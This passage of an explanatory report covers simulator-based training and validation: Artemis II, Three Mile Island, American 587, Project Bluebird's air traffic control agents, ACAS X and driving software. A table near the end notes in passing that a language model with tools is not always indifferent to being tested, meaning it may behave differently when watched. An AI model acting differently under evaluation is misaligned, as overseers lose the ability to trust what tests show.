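| Who has to be ready | One pilot | One operator | Four astronauts and their flight controllers |
| Who judges | An examiner authorised by the regulator | NRC examiners | NASA, which also runs the mission |
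| Experience of the real machine | Possibly none | Months on shift, or none with fuel at a new plant | None in flight |
| First real use | Passenger flights beside a check pilot | Shifts with other licensed operators | The mission |

The Artemis II crew had no equivalent of a check pilot and could not return to Earth within hours if something went wrong. According to NASA's *Preparing for Artemis II*, the astronauts therefore had to go beyond following procedures and understand the systems well enough to adapt when conditions changed.

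The Artemis crew used two main devices. One was a full-scale cabin mock-up. It had no working flight controls, but AmericaSpace's *A Day in the Life of an Artemis Crew* (2024) explains that its horizontal base let the crew practise living and working in the confined space. They needed the other device, the Orion Mission Simulator, for launch, re-entry and manual flying. It was connected to the real Mission Control room. According to NASA's *I Am Artemis*, the simulator sent the controllers data, sound and video with realistic delays, and its engineers wrote new malfunctions when instructors asked for ones it could not already simulate. One simulation lasted 30 hours.

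Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2* (2026) describes a flight controllers' rehearsal that a journalist watched in June 2025. Just before the decision to leave Earth orbit, the training team simulated a hot battery, a nitrogen leak in the main engine's tank, a stuck valve in the life-support system and a possible collision. The controllers masked the battery's sensor and reset a circuit breaker. The battery recharged, so they concluded that the temperature reading was false. They calculated a collision risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which their rules allowed. They also decided that the remaining nitrogen was enough for the burn and that the crew could still get home if the engine couldn't fire again, and the flight director gave a "go".

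The launch team rehearsed separately. By 10 December 2025 it had reached its 23rd simulation of fuelling and its 24th of the last part of the countdown (NASA, *Artemis II 23rd Cryo Simulation and 24th Terminal Count Simulation*, 2025). The launch director told NASA that some of these exercises end with a decision not to launch. This matters because a team that always launches in rehearsal may start to treat every fault as something to get past.

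The Canadian Space Agency's *Training to react in case of an emergency in space* reports that the astronauts, wearing their suits, rehearsed a cabin leak on 3 June 2025. The leak warning that Dobrijevic describes came ten months later. According to Notebookcheck, the crew and controllers checked the data, found normal pressure and temperature, and went ahead with the burn. The useful skill was checking whether the warning was true, which the controllers had also practised with the battery. But these accounts don't compare the team with a less practised one, and most descriptions of the training come from NASA itself.

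### What Three Mile Island's operators had practised

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. A light on the panel went out because the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

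As the pressure fell, steam forming elsewhere in the system raised the water level in the pressuriser by pushing water into it. The pressuriser is a tank with a cushion of steam that controls the pressure. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they relied on the pressuriser's. They had learned never to let that tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. So they cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water.

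The operators had trained partly on a simulator belonging to the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. It could not show the pressuriser's level rising while the coolant pressure fell, so an operator could reasonably learn from it that a high level meant plenty of water, which was false in the accident. The exercises also did not prepare operators for several failures at once.

The training had other weaknesses. The simulator's console differed from the plant's, and the instructors didn't know the plant's exact operating procedures. They had little contact with the company's designers and worked without a formal syllabus.

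The simulator's error could have been found before the accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the pressuriser's level rose. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several such warnings. One came from a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer, who had noticed that operators in an earlier event had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the accident, he urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but the Commission found that it sent none. The company had 18 months after Davis-Besse to run the same event on its simulator and see that the simulator's readings moved the wrong way.

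The commission called inappropriate operator action the main factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. But its reasons for that action included poor training and unclear procedures, according to the American Institute of Physics article. This division of responsibility is fair, because the operators were following a rule they had been trained to trust.

The commission recommended that every utility have ready access to a control-room simulator and that operators train on it regularly, but it did not require each plant to have its own. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set simulator requirements, and the NRC's 1987 rule tied simulators to particular plants. The commission started this change, but plant-specific simulators became compulsory only in 1991, 12 years after the accident. Even with an exact copy of their control room in 1979, operators would have learned the same mistake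 if the simulator had run on the same equations.

### American Airlines flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew through its wake, the rotating air that trails from an aircraft's wings. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other several times in about seven seconds. The aircraft swung from side to side until the load on its vertical fin was nearly twice the maximum its designers had to expect in service, and the fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

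In March 1997, the first officer took American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, a course in recovering from upsets. Plane & Pilot's *Pedal To The Metal* reports that the course taught pilots to use the rudder to help control a roll and suggested that even full rudder could be appropriate in some extreme situations. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy 747. The simulator then rolled the aircraft to around 90 degrees or more and temporarily cut the effect of the pilot's control wheel and pedals to prevent an early recovery.

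This gave every pilot a severe upset to recover from, but it also misled them about wakes. A pilot who pressed the pedal in the simulator saw no response at first, and could easily conclude that wakes call for large and forceful corrections. The real A300 responded at once. At 250 knots, a pilot needed to move a pedal only about 3 cm to reach the rudder's limit, compared with about 10 cm at low speed. According to NTSB slides on the course, it did not explain how the pedals behaved at higher speeds. The instructor could have avoided much of the harm by calling the exercise a recovery from a steep bank, without mentioning a 747.

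The NTSB found that the exercise "could have" given the first officer an exaggerated view of wake turbulence and taught him control strategies that would produce a very different response in flight, according to the list of findings published by the FAA (2022). The list also includes his own tendency to overreact to wakes. A captain who had flown with him told investigators that the first officer had used the rudder aggressively in an earlier wake and had said the course taught him to. This makes the link to the training more convincing, although many other pilots took the course without causing a similar accident.

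The NTSB's full report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer, American Airlines Flight 587* (2004), gives the first officer's unnecessary and excessive pedal movements as the cause of the loads that broke the fin. It lists the rudder system's design and elements of the training programme as contributing factors. The staff's draft had listed training before the rudder design, but the board voted to reverse the order, with two members against, according to a footnote in an NTSB letter. Neither version made training the main cause, and the evidence would not have supported that.

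In August 1997, representatives of Airbus, Boeing and the FAA also wrote to American with concerns about the course, including its emphasis on the rudder.

### Rehearsed responses and evidence-based training

Airline pilots have traditionally faced the same failures at each check, including an engine failure near lift-off. After several checks, they expect the engine to fail at a particular speed and have already chosen their response. A rehearsed response is valuable when pilots have only seconds to act and the cue is unmistakable. It helps less when the failure is unexpected, as in Casner's study, and it is risky when the same warning can have several causes.

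Victor Glover, the Artemis II pilot, had encountered such a warning on an earlier flight. Just after his SpaceX capsule separated from its rocket, an alert indicated that the thermal control system had failed. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the only procedure for this alert was to begin an emergency return to Earth. Glover opened the procedure but noticed that other readings showed normal cooling, and his commander called the ground. The alert had come from a momentary false reading, so the crew would have abandoned a healthy flight if they had followed the procedure.

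Evidence-based training is meant to prepare airline pilots for both kinds of failure. The International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual for it in 2013. Airlines choose topics using accident reports, flight recordings and other operational data, grouped by aircraft generation. A session starts with a realistic flight while the instructor assesses the crew. The pilots then practise manoeuvres that need a rehearsed response, and finally work through varied scenarios aimed at their weaknesses. Instructors grade skills such as communication, workload management and manual flying, as well as whether the pilots complete the manoeuvres.

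There is little firm evidence of how well this training works. The experiment in which varied training helped pilots handle an unexpected situation supports the principle, but it did not test a whole airline programme. Airlines can track the grades instructors give, but higher grades may reflect better pilots or more lenient instructors. To tell the difference, an airline can have several instructors grade the same recorded session. Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether training has improved safety. If fatal accidents happen once in five million flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one per decade, so several years without one after a change in training would be weak evidence that the change helped.

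The method also works less well for the first crew of a new aircraft, because there are no data from its service. Data from similar aircraft can help with bad weather or poor communication, but they can't include the failure of a function that no earlier aircraft had. For such failures, trainers have to use the designers' hazard analysis and the faults that appeared during testing.

### Checking what the crew has learned

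A crew's score on a practised scenario is weak evidence that training has worked. The examiner should also test the crew on a version it has never seen, with the same underlying fault but a different starting state or a missing alarm. If all eight crews pass the practised version but only four pass an equally difficult new one, the drop suggests that some memorised the scenario. With only eight crews, the true pass rate on the new version could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the examiner should also look at why the four failed.

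The examiner can also pause the run and ask operators what they expect to happen next. At Three Mile Island, an operator might have known the rule about the pressuriser and still been unable to explain why its level was rising as the pressure fell. The examiner should repeat some tests after a few weeks without practice, and score the first attempt without a warm-up. For tasks that are safe to practise in the real machine, the examiner can also check the transfer effectiveness ratio.

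Several signs suggest that trainees have learned the simulator instead of the machine:

- They act before the instruments show a problem, perhaps because they have noticed the instructor reaching for a keyboard.
- They do well on one simulator but badly on another that represents the same machine.
- They rely on a control technique that works only because of a known error in the simulator.
- They expect every warning to be genuine, or every exercise to end in an emergency.

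The first crews should also operate as much of the real machine as they safely can before release. Reactor operators can use the real control room while engineers heat and pressurise the plant without fuel. Pilots can compare the simulator with early flights, and astronauts can sit in the real capsule during countdown rehearsals. Crews should write down beforehand what they expect to happen, because people easily forget a surprise once they have an explanation for it.

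Some differences between a simulator and the spacecraft become visible only in flight. Artemis II entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed, according to NASA (2026). But after flying Orion by hand near its discarded rocket stage, Glover told reporters that it "flew better than the sim in all areas", as Aerospace America reports. A simulator that is harder to fly than the spacecraft is safer than one that is easier, but pilots can still learn unnecessary corrections from it. The manual flying demonstration lasted about 70 minutes, according to NASA, and engineers can use the recordings to correct the simulator for later crews.

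## Putting a decision-making algorithm through an operator's simulator test

Trainee controllers at NATS, the UK's leading air traffic control provider, take their first practical exams on a simulator. In 2025, two experimental computer programs took a version of the same exams. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, had built these "agents", which choose instructions for aircraft. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain why they wanted an exam in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. After fifty years of research, controllers have tools that predict conflicts between aircraft, but none in operation that decides what to do about them. The researchers put much of the blame on academics who simplify the job to suit their methods, so that an agent can do well on a problem that controllers don't face.

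### A simulated copy of UK airspace

The agents work in a digital twin, a simulator that takes in data from the real system it represents. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which represents the high-level airspace run from the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user chooses a sector (a block of airspace) for the agent to control. Aircraft outside it follow their recorded paths, and the twin starts simulating each one when it enters the sector. The recorded traffic can't react to the agent, so aircraft keep arriving even when a neighbouring controller would have held them back. Having people control the neighbouring sectors avoids this problem.

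To simulate an aircraft, the twin needs to know how fast it will climb or descend. Apart from a correction for air temperature, the standard model from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses this equation:

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × share of the energy that goes into height

The standard model gives each aircraft type one set of values, so every Boeing 737-800 descends from a given level in the same way. Real descents vary with the aircraft's weight, the airline's procedures and the pilots' timing. The Bluebird researchers therefore trained a model on recorded flights to learn how the speed, thrust and drag vary. This model describes each flight as an average curve plus varying amounts of a few typical deviations. The twin draws those amounts at random, which produces aircraft that descend faster or slower than average but still satisfy the equation.

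Pepper and colleagues compared predictions with a week of real 737-800 descents in July 2019. The learned model's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for the standard model. This is a big improvement, but an aircraft that descends 566 feet per minute too slowly is 1,132 feet too high after two minutes, and controllers may be relying on a gap of only 1,000 feet. The model's training data also came from July to September 2019, which includes the test week (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*). Even if the researchers kept those flights out of the training, the comparison is weak evidence of the model's accuracy in winter or under procedures that have changed since.

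The simulated flights should also vary as much as real ones. For the time a 737-800 takes to reach the bottom of its descent, the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions was 0.158. So if half the real aircraft have levelled off by a given time, the simulated share could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%. Whether that is close enough depends on the use, and Pepper and colleagues leave regulators to set limits in future.

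Keane and colleagues organise such results into an assurance case, which is like a safety case but is meant to show that the twin is accurate enough for its use. They check the recorded data against the real world, then the twin's replay against the data, then the predictions against the replay. The order matters because an error in one step carries into the next. For example, the records sometimes label the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now", and a simulated aircraft would then start down too early even if the model of its performance were perfect. They use radar data to find and relabel these cases. The twin also has no holding patterns and treats "this speed or greater" as an exact speed. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use.

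NATS (2026) reports that it also used a platform based on the technology to help assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. That use needs its own validation, because a twin that exposes an agent's mistakes could still rank applicants badly.

### Copying the college's exercises

For the exam, the twin runs a copy of the training college simulator's aircraft model instead of the learned model, so that agents face the same conflicts as trainees. To check the copy, Carvell and colleagues fed the twin the instructions that trainees had given in earlier runs and compared each aircraft's path with the college's recording. College instructors suggested allowing differences of up to 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, half the minimum separation between aircraft.

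| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within the limits | Average horizontal error (nautical miles) | Average vertical error (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 | 32 |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 | 37 |

The limits are looser than they look because the errors of two aircraft can add up. If one aircraft is 2.5 miles too far east and another is 2.5 miles too far west, the distance between them is wrong by 5 miles, which is enough to create or remove a conflict. The researchers checked by hand every aircraft that exceeded a limit, but this would miss two aircraft that were both just within the limits. The small average errors, about a tenth of the limits at most, are more reassuring.

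These percentages compare one simulator with another. They are good evidence that the agents faced the same exercises as the trainees, but they can't show that either simulator reproduces how real aircraft fly.

### An exam written for people

NATS's basic course lasts five months. Trainees work through about 30 practice exercises in an imaginary sector called Medway, with someone playing the pilots, and then take exam exercises they haven't seen. Bluebird kept this arrangement. Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the exam exercises stayed hidden so that nobody could tune an agent to them.

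In the exam, each agent controlled traffic for three 30-minute runs. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered the reports together and graded each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory overall. To pass, a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency. There is no fixed pass mark, because the assessor has to distinguish a small isolated slip from a repeated flaw in technique.

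Trainees are graded on six competencies, but the agents were graded on only four: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The researchers left out communication and human factors because the agents sent instructions through software instead of a radio. They also fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. A pass would therefore have covered only part of the first course, and human trainees need much more training after that course to qualify.

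The exam depends on instructors' judgment, so the researchers separately tested how consistently instructors grade. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59 and Kendall's W was 0.64. Both measures equal 1 when instructors rank the runs identically and are around 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The agreement was well above chance, and instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. But with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors could still easily disagree about one run, so the assessor's review of the written evidence is important. Instructors could also agree and still be wrong about how a candidate would handle real traffic.

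### The grades

Neither agent had learned its decisions from data. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. Falcon is an optimiser that makes many small changes to the planned routes and heights and keeps the ones that work better.

| Agent and exam | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
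| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The written reports helped the developers. In January, the assessor noted that three aircraft had not reached the level at which Hawk was supposed to hand them over. The developers gave those levels more priority, and in August every aircraft reached its level. They also changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier, which improved its planning grade. But the August exam apparently used the same three exercises, and by then the developers had read detailed comments on Hawk's mistakes in them. New exercises would have given stronger evidence that Hawk had improved in general.

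In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS gives another reason for the January results. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He concludes that the problem was a lack of processing power, not the agent's logic. This lack may explain poor planning, but more processing power would not by itself make an agent allow for an aircraft that descends late.

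### Separated, but not safe

Both agents failed on safety, although neither let any aircraft get too close together. The assessor criticised Hawk for one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. If these seven criticisms came from one set of three runs, the assessor made about one every 13 minutes.

Controllers ensure separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if something goes wrong and nobody gives another instruction. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and another has to descend from 36,000 feet across its path. A program predicts that the second will be down to 28,000 feet when they cross in four minutes, so it clears the whole descent. If the second aircraft descends 566 feet per minute more slowly than predicted, it will be only about 260 feet above the first when they cross. A careful controller would stop the descent at 31,000 feet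 until the two had passed, which would keep them at least 1,000 feet apart even if the radio failed.

The simulator alone could not expose this weakness. Keane and colleagues point out that the college's simulated flights lack the hidden variation of real ones, so an agent could rely on an exact prediction without anything going wrong. A computer that only counted losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety score. The instructors failed them because they knew how real aircraft vary, which is a strong argument for having experts grade a decision-making program.

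Even the perfect score would have been weak evidence. If losses of separation occur at random, 90 minutes without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as two an hour. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade after August because it was satisfactory in three of four areas, which is generous given that the fourth was safety.

### Learned agents and live traffic

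Project Bluebird has built five mature agents. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Pepper and colleagues list only the two rounds of exams in 2025, and neither included a learned agent. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a plan to put another agent through the exam, with instructors also judging whether its decisions are logical and easy to follow. The published grades therefore show that the exam can find faults in a decision-making program, but they do not yet show how a learned agent would perform.

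This exam might be harder for a learned agent that trained on perfectly predictable aircraft. Pepper and colleagues warn that such programs can learn those exact paths and then do badly with real traffic. Training on the twin's varied aircraft might make the exam easier, because the agent's reward falls whenever a slow descent causes a conflict, which gives it a reason to leave a margin. The reward has to penalise plans that succeeded only by luck as well as those that failed, and the researchers are still working with instructors to quantify good technique.

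The project also plans a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live data and makes decisions that nobody carries out. Keane and colleagues call it the world's first for a sector of airspace and report that the project has gained access to a live data feed. According to Aerospace America, the trial is planned for 2026. In a March 2026 update on the project, NATS mentioned awards and continuing research but not the trial.

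A shadow trial would test how the agent handles things that the exam can't include, such as late radar data, wrong wind forecasts and unusual requests from pilots. But it can't show where the agent's decisions would have led. Suppose the agent would turn one aircraft at 10:02, but the human controller turns the other one instead. By 10:03 the conflict has gone, and the agent is responding to a situation the controller created. Researchers can avoid this by copying the live situation into the twin at 10:02 and letting the agent continue from there, although the traffic after that point is then simulated rather than real.

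### ACAS X and its millions of encounters

Aviation has tested another decision-making program on a much larger scale. If two airliners come dangerously close, equipment in the cockpit tells the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers wrote the rules of the existing system, TCAS, largely by hand. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the FAA, had a computer calculate the rules for its successor, ACAS X.

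The researchers describe an encounter with a few numbers, such as the difference in height, each aircraft's rate of climb and the time until they pass. They assign a probability to each way the aircraft might move next, and a penalty to each outcome. The computer starts from when the aircraft pass and works backwards, second by second, to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. It stores the answers in a table, where the equipment looks them up in flight.

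Suppose, using invented figures, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 5. If the chance of a collision is 0.2% without an alert and 0.02% with one, the average penalty is 20 points without an alert and 2 + 5 = 7 with one, so the system tells the pilots to act. If the chances are 0.03% and 0.01%, the average penalty is 3 without an alert and 1 + 5 = 6 with one, so the system gives no alert. The table's advice is good only if people chose good probabilities and penalties.

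Engineers therefore tested it in fast-time simulation on millions of encounters, which a separate model generated from radar recordings. A million independent encounters without a collision would put the 95% upper bound on the collision rate at about 3 in a million, for encounters like those in the model. The FAA flew a prototype in 2013, and tests with pilots and controllers followed the simulations.

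Tests with people were necessary because the standard fast-time model assumes that pilots begin to respond five seconds after the first alert, but some respond later or not at all. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after a controller told one crew to descend while TCAS was telling it to climb. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) draw the usual lesson in *AIRHILT* that pilots must follow the equipment when it conflicts with the controller. A fast-time test in which every simulated pilot follows the equipment can't reveal that conflict.

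Unlike the testing of ACAS X, the Bluebird exam has too few runs to estimate how often something goes wrong. The twin could provide enough, because it can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. To support a claim of fewer than one loss of separation in 10,000 hours, engineers would need about 30,000 simulated hours without one, which would take 25 days on one computer at that speed. They should use the learned aircraft model, so that plans with no margin sometimes fail.

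But fast-time runs can't replace the instructors. Collision avoidance is a narrow task with a few possible pieces of advice and an obvious worst outcome, whereas Carvell and colleagues argue that good controlling is much harder to reduce to numbers. The exam supports their argument, since the agents' most serious fault did not appear in the count of separation losses.

ACAS X's tables are computed rather than learned, though the difference can be small in practice. The tables for a version intended for drones were so large that researchers trained neural networks to imitate them in far less memory. Other researchers then proved mathematically that some of these networks followed certain rules for every input in a given range, and found inputs for which networks broke other rules. Proof can cover cases that no simulation has run, but it can only check rules that somebody has written down.

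### When a person works with the program

In the near term, an agent is more likely to work with a controller than to replace one. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe two possible arrangements: the agent controls the sector while a person supervises, or the person controls it while the agent makes suggestions. They observed work in two UK operations rooms and found that controllers trust their current tools only conditionally. Controllers learn when a tool tends to be wrong, and they check it against other tools when in doubt. A controller who first uses an agent in a simulator trial does not yet know when its suggestions tend to be wrong.

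*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes prototype AI assistants that licensed pilots and controllers have tried in simulators. One directs a startled pilot's attention to the instruments that matter, another helps a crew choose a new destination in bad weather, and a third does repetitive tasks for an airport controller, who can veto them. Kirwan uses the prototypes to try out a list of 165 design requirements, which he considers workable for design teams. Checking a design against the list helps find gaps in it, but does not measure whether crews with an assistant make better decisions.

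Other studies measure only part of the problem. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) describes a tool that identifies which aircraft affect one another, and a survey in which controllers assessed 50 still pictures of traffic. The survey can show whether the tool agrees with controllers, but not whether it helps them in time. Garib and colleagues timed an assistant that uses radio speech and camera images to detect conflicts on the runway. Its first warning took 7.7 seconds on average, mostly for speech recognition. An aircraft landing at 140 knots travels about 550 metres in that time, before anyone has begun to respond.

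In a more revealing experiment about ten years ago, Westin, Borst and Hilburn showed 16 professional controllers recordings of human solutions, presented as suggestions from automation. Controllers accepted suggestions more often, and responded faster, when the solution was their own from an earlier session rather than a colleague's. Controllers can therefore reject sound advice simply because its style differs from their own. Falcon would probably have this problem, because it tends to produce highly optimised paths rather than follow the orderly techniques that controllers learn.

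### Why the hundredth decision differs from the first

People's reliance on an advisory algorithm changes as they use it. They may stop checking it, get tired of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, just over half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose comparing four groups at the same point in time. The table applies this comparison to controllers, using invented figures.

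| Controllers, in month three of a trial | Good decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the adviser | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 90% |
| Have had it for three months | 84% |
| Had it for three months and have just lost it | 74% |

The adviser at first improves results by 10 percentage points, and a one-day simulator trial would detect only this effect. Habituation then reduces the gain by 6 points, to 4 overall. The last group does 6 points worse than controllers who never had the adviser, because its members have lost some of their skill. This loss matters most when the adviser fails. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to stay qualified, and Procter and Rouncefield suggest that people who supervise agents also continue to do hands-on work.

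To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi would assign some people to have the adviser throughout and others never to have it. The rest would start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead switch the advice on and off at random from one decision to the next. That design can give biased results, because the decisions without advice come from people whose habits the adviser has already changed. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that nobody updates the algorithm during the trial, which may be hard to arrange for a product still in development.

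Few organisations can put licensed controllers in a simulator every day for three months. A reasonable compromise is to bring the same controllers back once a week, let the adviser be right nearly all the time, and include one unannounced wrong suggestion late in the series. The final session should run without the adviser.

### What the regulators ask for

Regulators have published more principles than tests. Pepper and colleagues found no detailed published standard for either machine learning or digital twins in air traffic management. The main documents are these:

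| Regulator | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Guidance for machine-learning applications at Levels 1 and 2 (2024) | Guidance, not binding |
| EASA | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (November 2025) | Proposal, with comments due by February 2026 |
| FAA | Roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) | Plan, not a rule |
| NRC | Strategic plan for AI (2023) | Plan for the agency's own preparation, covering 2023 to 2027 |
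| NRC, with the British and Canadian regulators | Considerations for AI in nuclear applications (2024) | Shared principles, not binding |

EASA's guidance is the most specific. It sorts systems into levels by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work in a team with them, and Level 3 systems are largely or wholly independent. Keane and colleagues place the Bluebird agents between Levels 2 and 3, so guidance for Levels 1 and 2 may not cover everything the agents could do.

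EASA asks developers of a learned model to define the range of conditions in which it will operate and to show that their data cover that range. One suggested method is to divide the range into boxes, for example by height, speed and wind, and check that each box contains enough examples. Developers must keep separate data for training, for adjusting the model and for the final test. The system should also indicate how uncertain its predictions are and warn users when conditions move outside the range. Keane and colleagues suggest that an agent could hand control back to a person at that point, but this is sensible only if the person has enough time to take over.

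In its roadmap, the FAA separates programs that stop learning before release from those that continue to learn in service. It favours starting with low-risk uses and building on experience. The agency's new traffic-planning tool, SMART, is one such use. It forecasts demand and weather and suggests small changes to schedules and routes, but human controllers still keep aircraft apart. The FAA launched it around Washington in September 2026 in a limited mode. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it, and that the agency will continue testing as it expands the tool.

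There is little public evidence for SMART. In May, the FAA's administrator said that three companies' digital twins represented the airspace at "about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). Nobody can interpret that number without knowing what the companies measured and how large an error they allowed. Bluebird's 92.1% is lower but more informative, because it comes with a stated limit and comparison. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had no part in designing or testing SMART. Individual controllers may have taken part, but leaving out the union missed a chance to learn how the tool would affect controllers' work.

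The NRC's strategic plan prepares the agency to review AI but doesn't set a simulator test for it. The paper with Britain and Canada recommends more scrutiny when a system has more autonomy or its failure would do more harm. A plant owner who wanted a machine-learning adviser in the control room would therefore have to test it as part of the ordinary integrated system validation. Testers could add scenarios in which the adviser gives wrong advice with high confidence. The NRC's review guide also calls for owners to monitor operators' performance after the control room enters service. This monitoring would need to last long enough to show whether crews had stopped checking the advice.

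## Which simulator lessons apply to machine-learning systems

Simulators earned trust in aviation and nuclear power under favourable conditions. Engineers knew the physics, and the machine had a limited operating range, kept the same design between test and release, and behaved the same whether or not it was being tested. The tests were also harmless, since a simulated crash can't hurt anyone. Machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error, meet these conditions to very different degrees. The table compares driving software, the learned pilots that the US Air Force has flown in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and a language model that can use tools such as a web browser.

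| Condition | Driving software | Learned pilot on the X-62A | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Yes for the car, no for other road users | Yes for the aircraft | Mostly no, because people and other software surround it |
| Bounded operating range | On paper, with great variety inside it | Yes, and narrow | Rarely |
| Fixed design | Until the next update | No, engineers changed it between flights | Until the next version |
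| Indifference to testing | Probably | Probably | Not always |
| Harmless test | In simulation, but not on the road | In simulation; in flight, a safety pilot stands by | Only if engineers seal off the test environment |

### What the physics no longer covers

An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly. If it handles well at 200 and 250 knots, an engineer can be fairly confident about 225, so a limited set of tests can represent a wide range of flying. Engineers can't make the same inference about learned software. A driving program may detect a cyclist in sunshine and in shade but miss the same cyclist in the patchy light under a tree, and nobody can predict what it will do between tested conditions by reading its rule for recognising cyclists.

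Engineers can copy software exactly, so a simulator can run the real program, whereas the Ariane 5 tests relied on a model of the guidance units. But engineers still have to model everything the program receives. This is manageable if the program receives a few numbers, such as an aircraft's height and speed and the position of another aircraft. If it receives camera pictures, the simulator has to reproduce wet tarmac, low sun and a dirty lens. A human driver brakes for a slightly cartoonish pedestrian, but a learned program may depend on textures that a person wouldn't notice, so a picture that convinces people may still be inaccurate in ways that affect the program.

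A sprinkler rig can deliver the same number of millimetres of artificial rain per hour in every test, but *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that control and repeatability are not enough without a comparison with real data. If the rig's drops are larger than natural ones, they may hide a pedestrian from a laser scanner more or less than real rain of the same intensity would.

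No equation predicts what a frustrated customer will type next, so developers testing a language model often have another language model play the customer. This covers many cases quickly, but two models with similar training may miss the same problems.

### Driving software and the sim-to-real gap

Developers of driving software state the conditions in which it may operate, for example on motorways in daylight at up to 130 km/h. Driving conditions vary greatly even within these limits, although the limits resemble an aircraft's operating range. Twelve factors with four settings each, such as the weather, the road surface and the behaviour of the car in front, give nearly 17 million combinations.

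Road testing alone isn't enough to show that automated driving software is safe. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a program's death rate is no higher, a developer would need roughly 250 million miles without a death. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose the public to the failures they are meant to find.

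Developers therefore depend on simulation, and on knowing its sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the real world. The gap can cause false confidence, if the program fails on the road in situations it handled in simulation, or false alarms, if engineers spend weeks fixing a failure that only the simulator produces. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured both in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated encounters with a pedestrian and repeated some of them with a real car on a test track in California. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. False alarms were more common, but the 6.7% of cases that were safe in simulation and unsafe on the track matter more, because a developer who relied on the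 simulator would have stopped looking at them. Both percentages are rough because there were few track runs.

To validate a test tool, engineers run the same scenario in the tool and with a real car, then compare the two paths. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines physical and virtual testing, and a check of its results against road data using several measures. One is Theil's inequality coefficient, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst possible one. For a single positive measurement, it is:

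difference between the simulated and real values ÷ their sum

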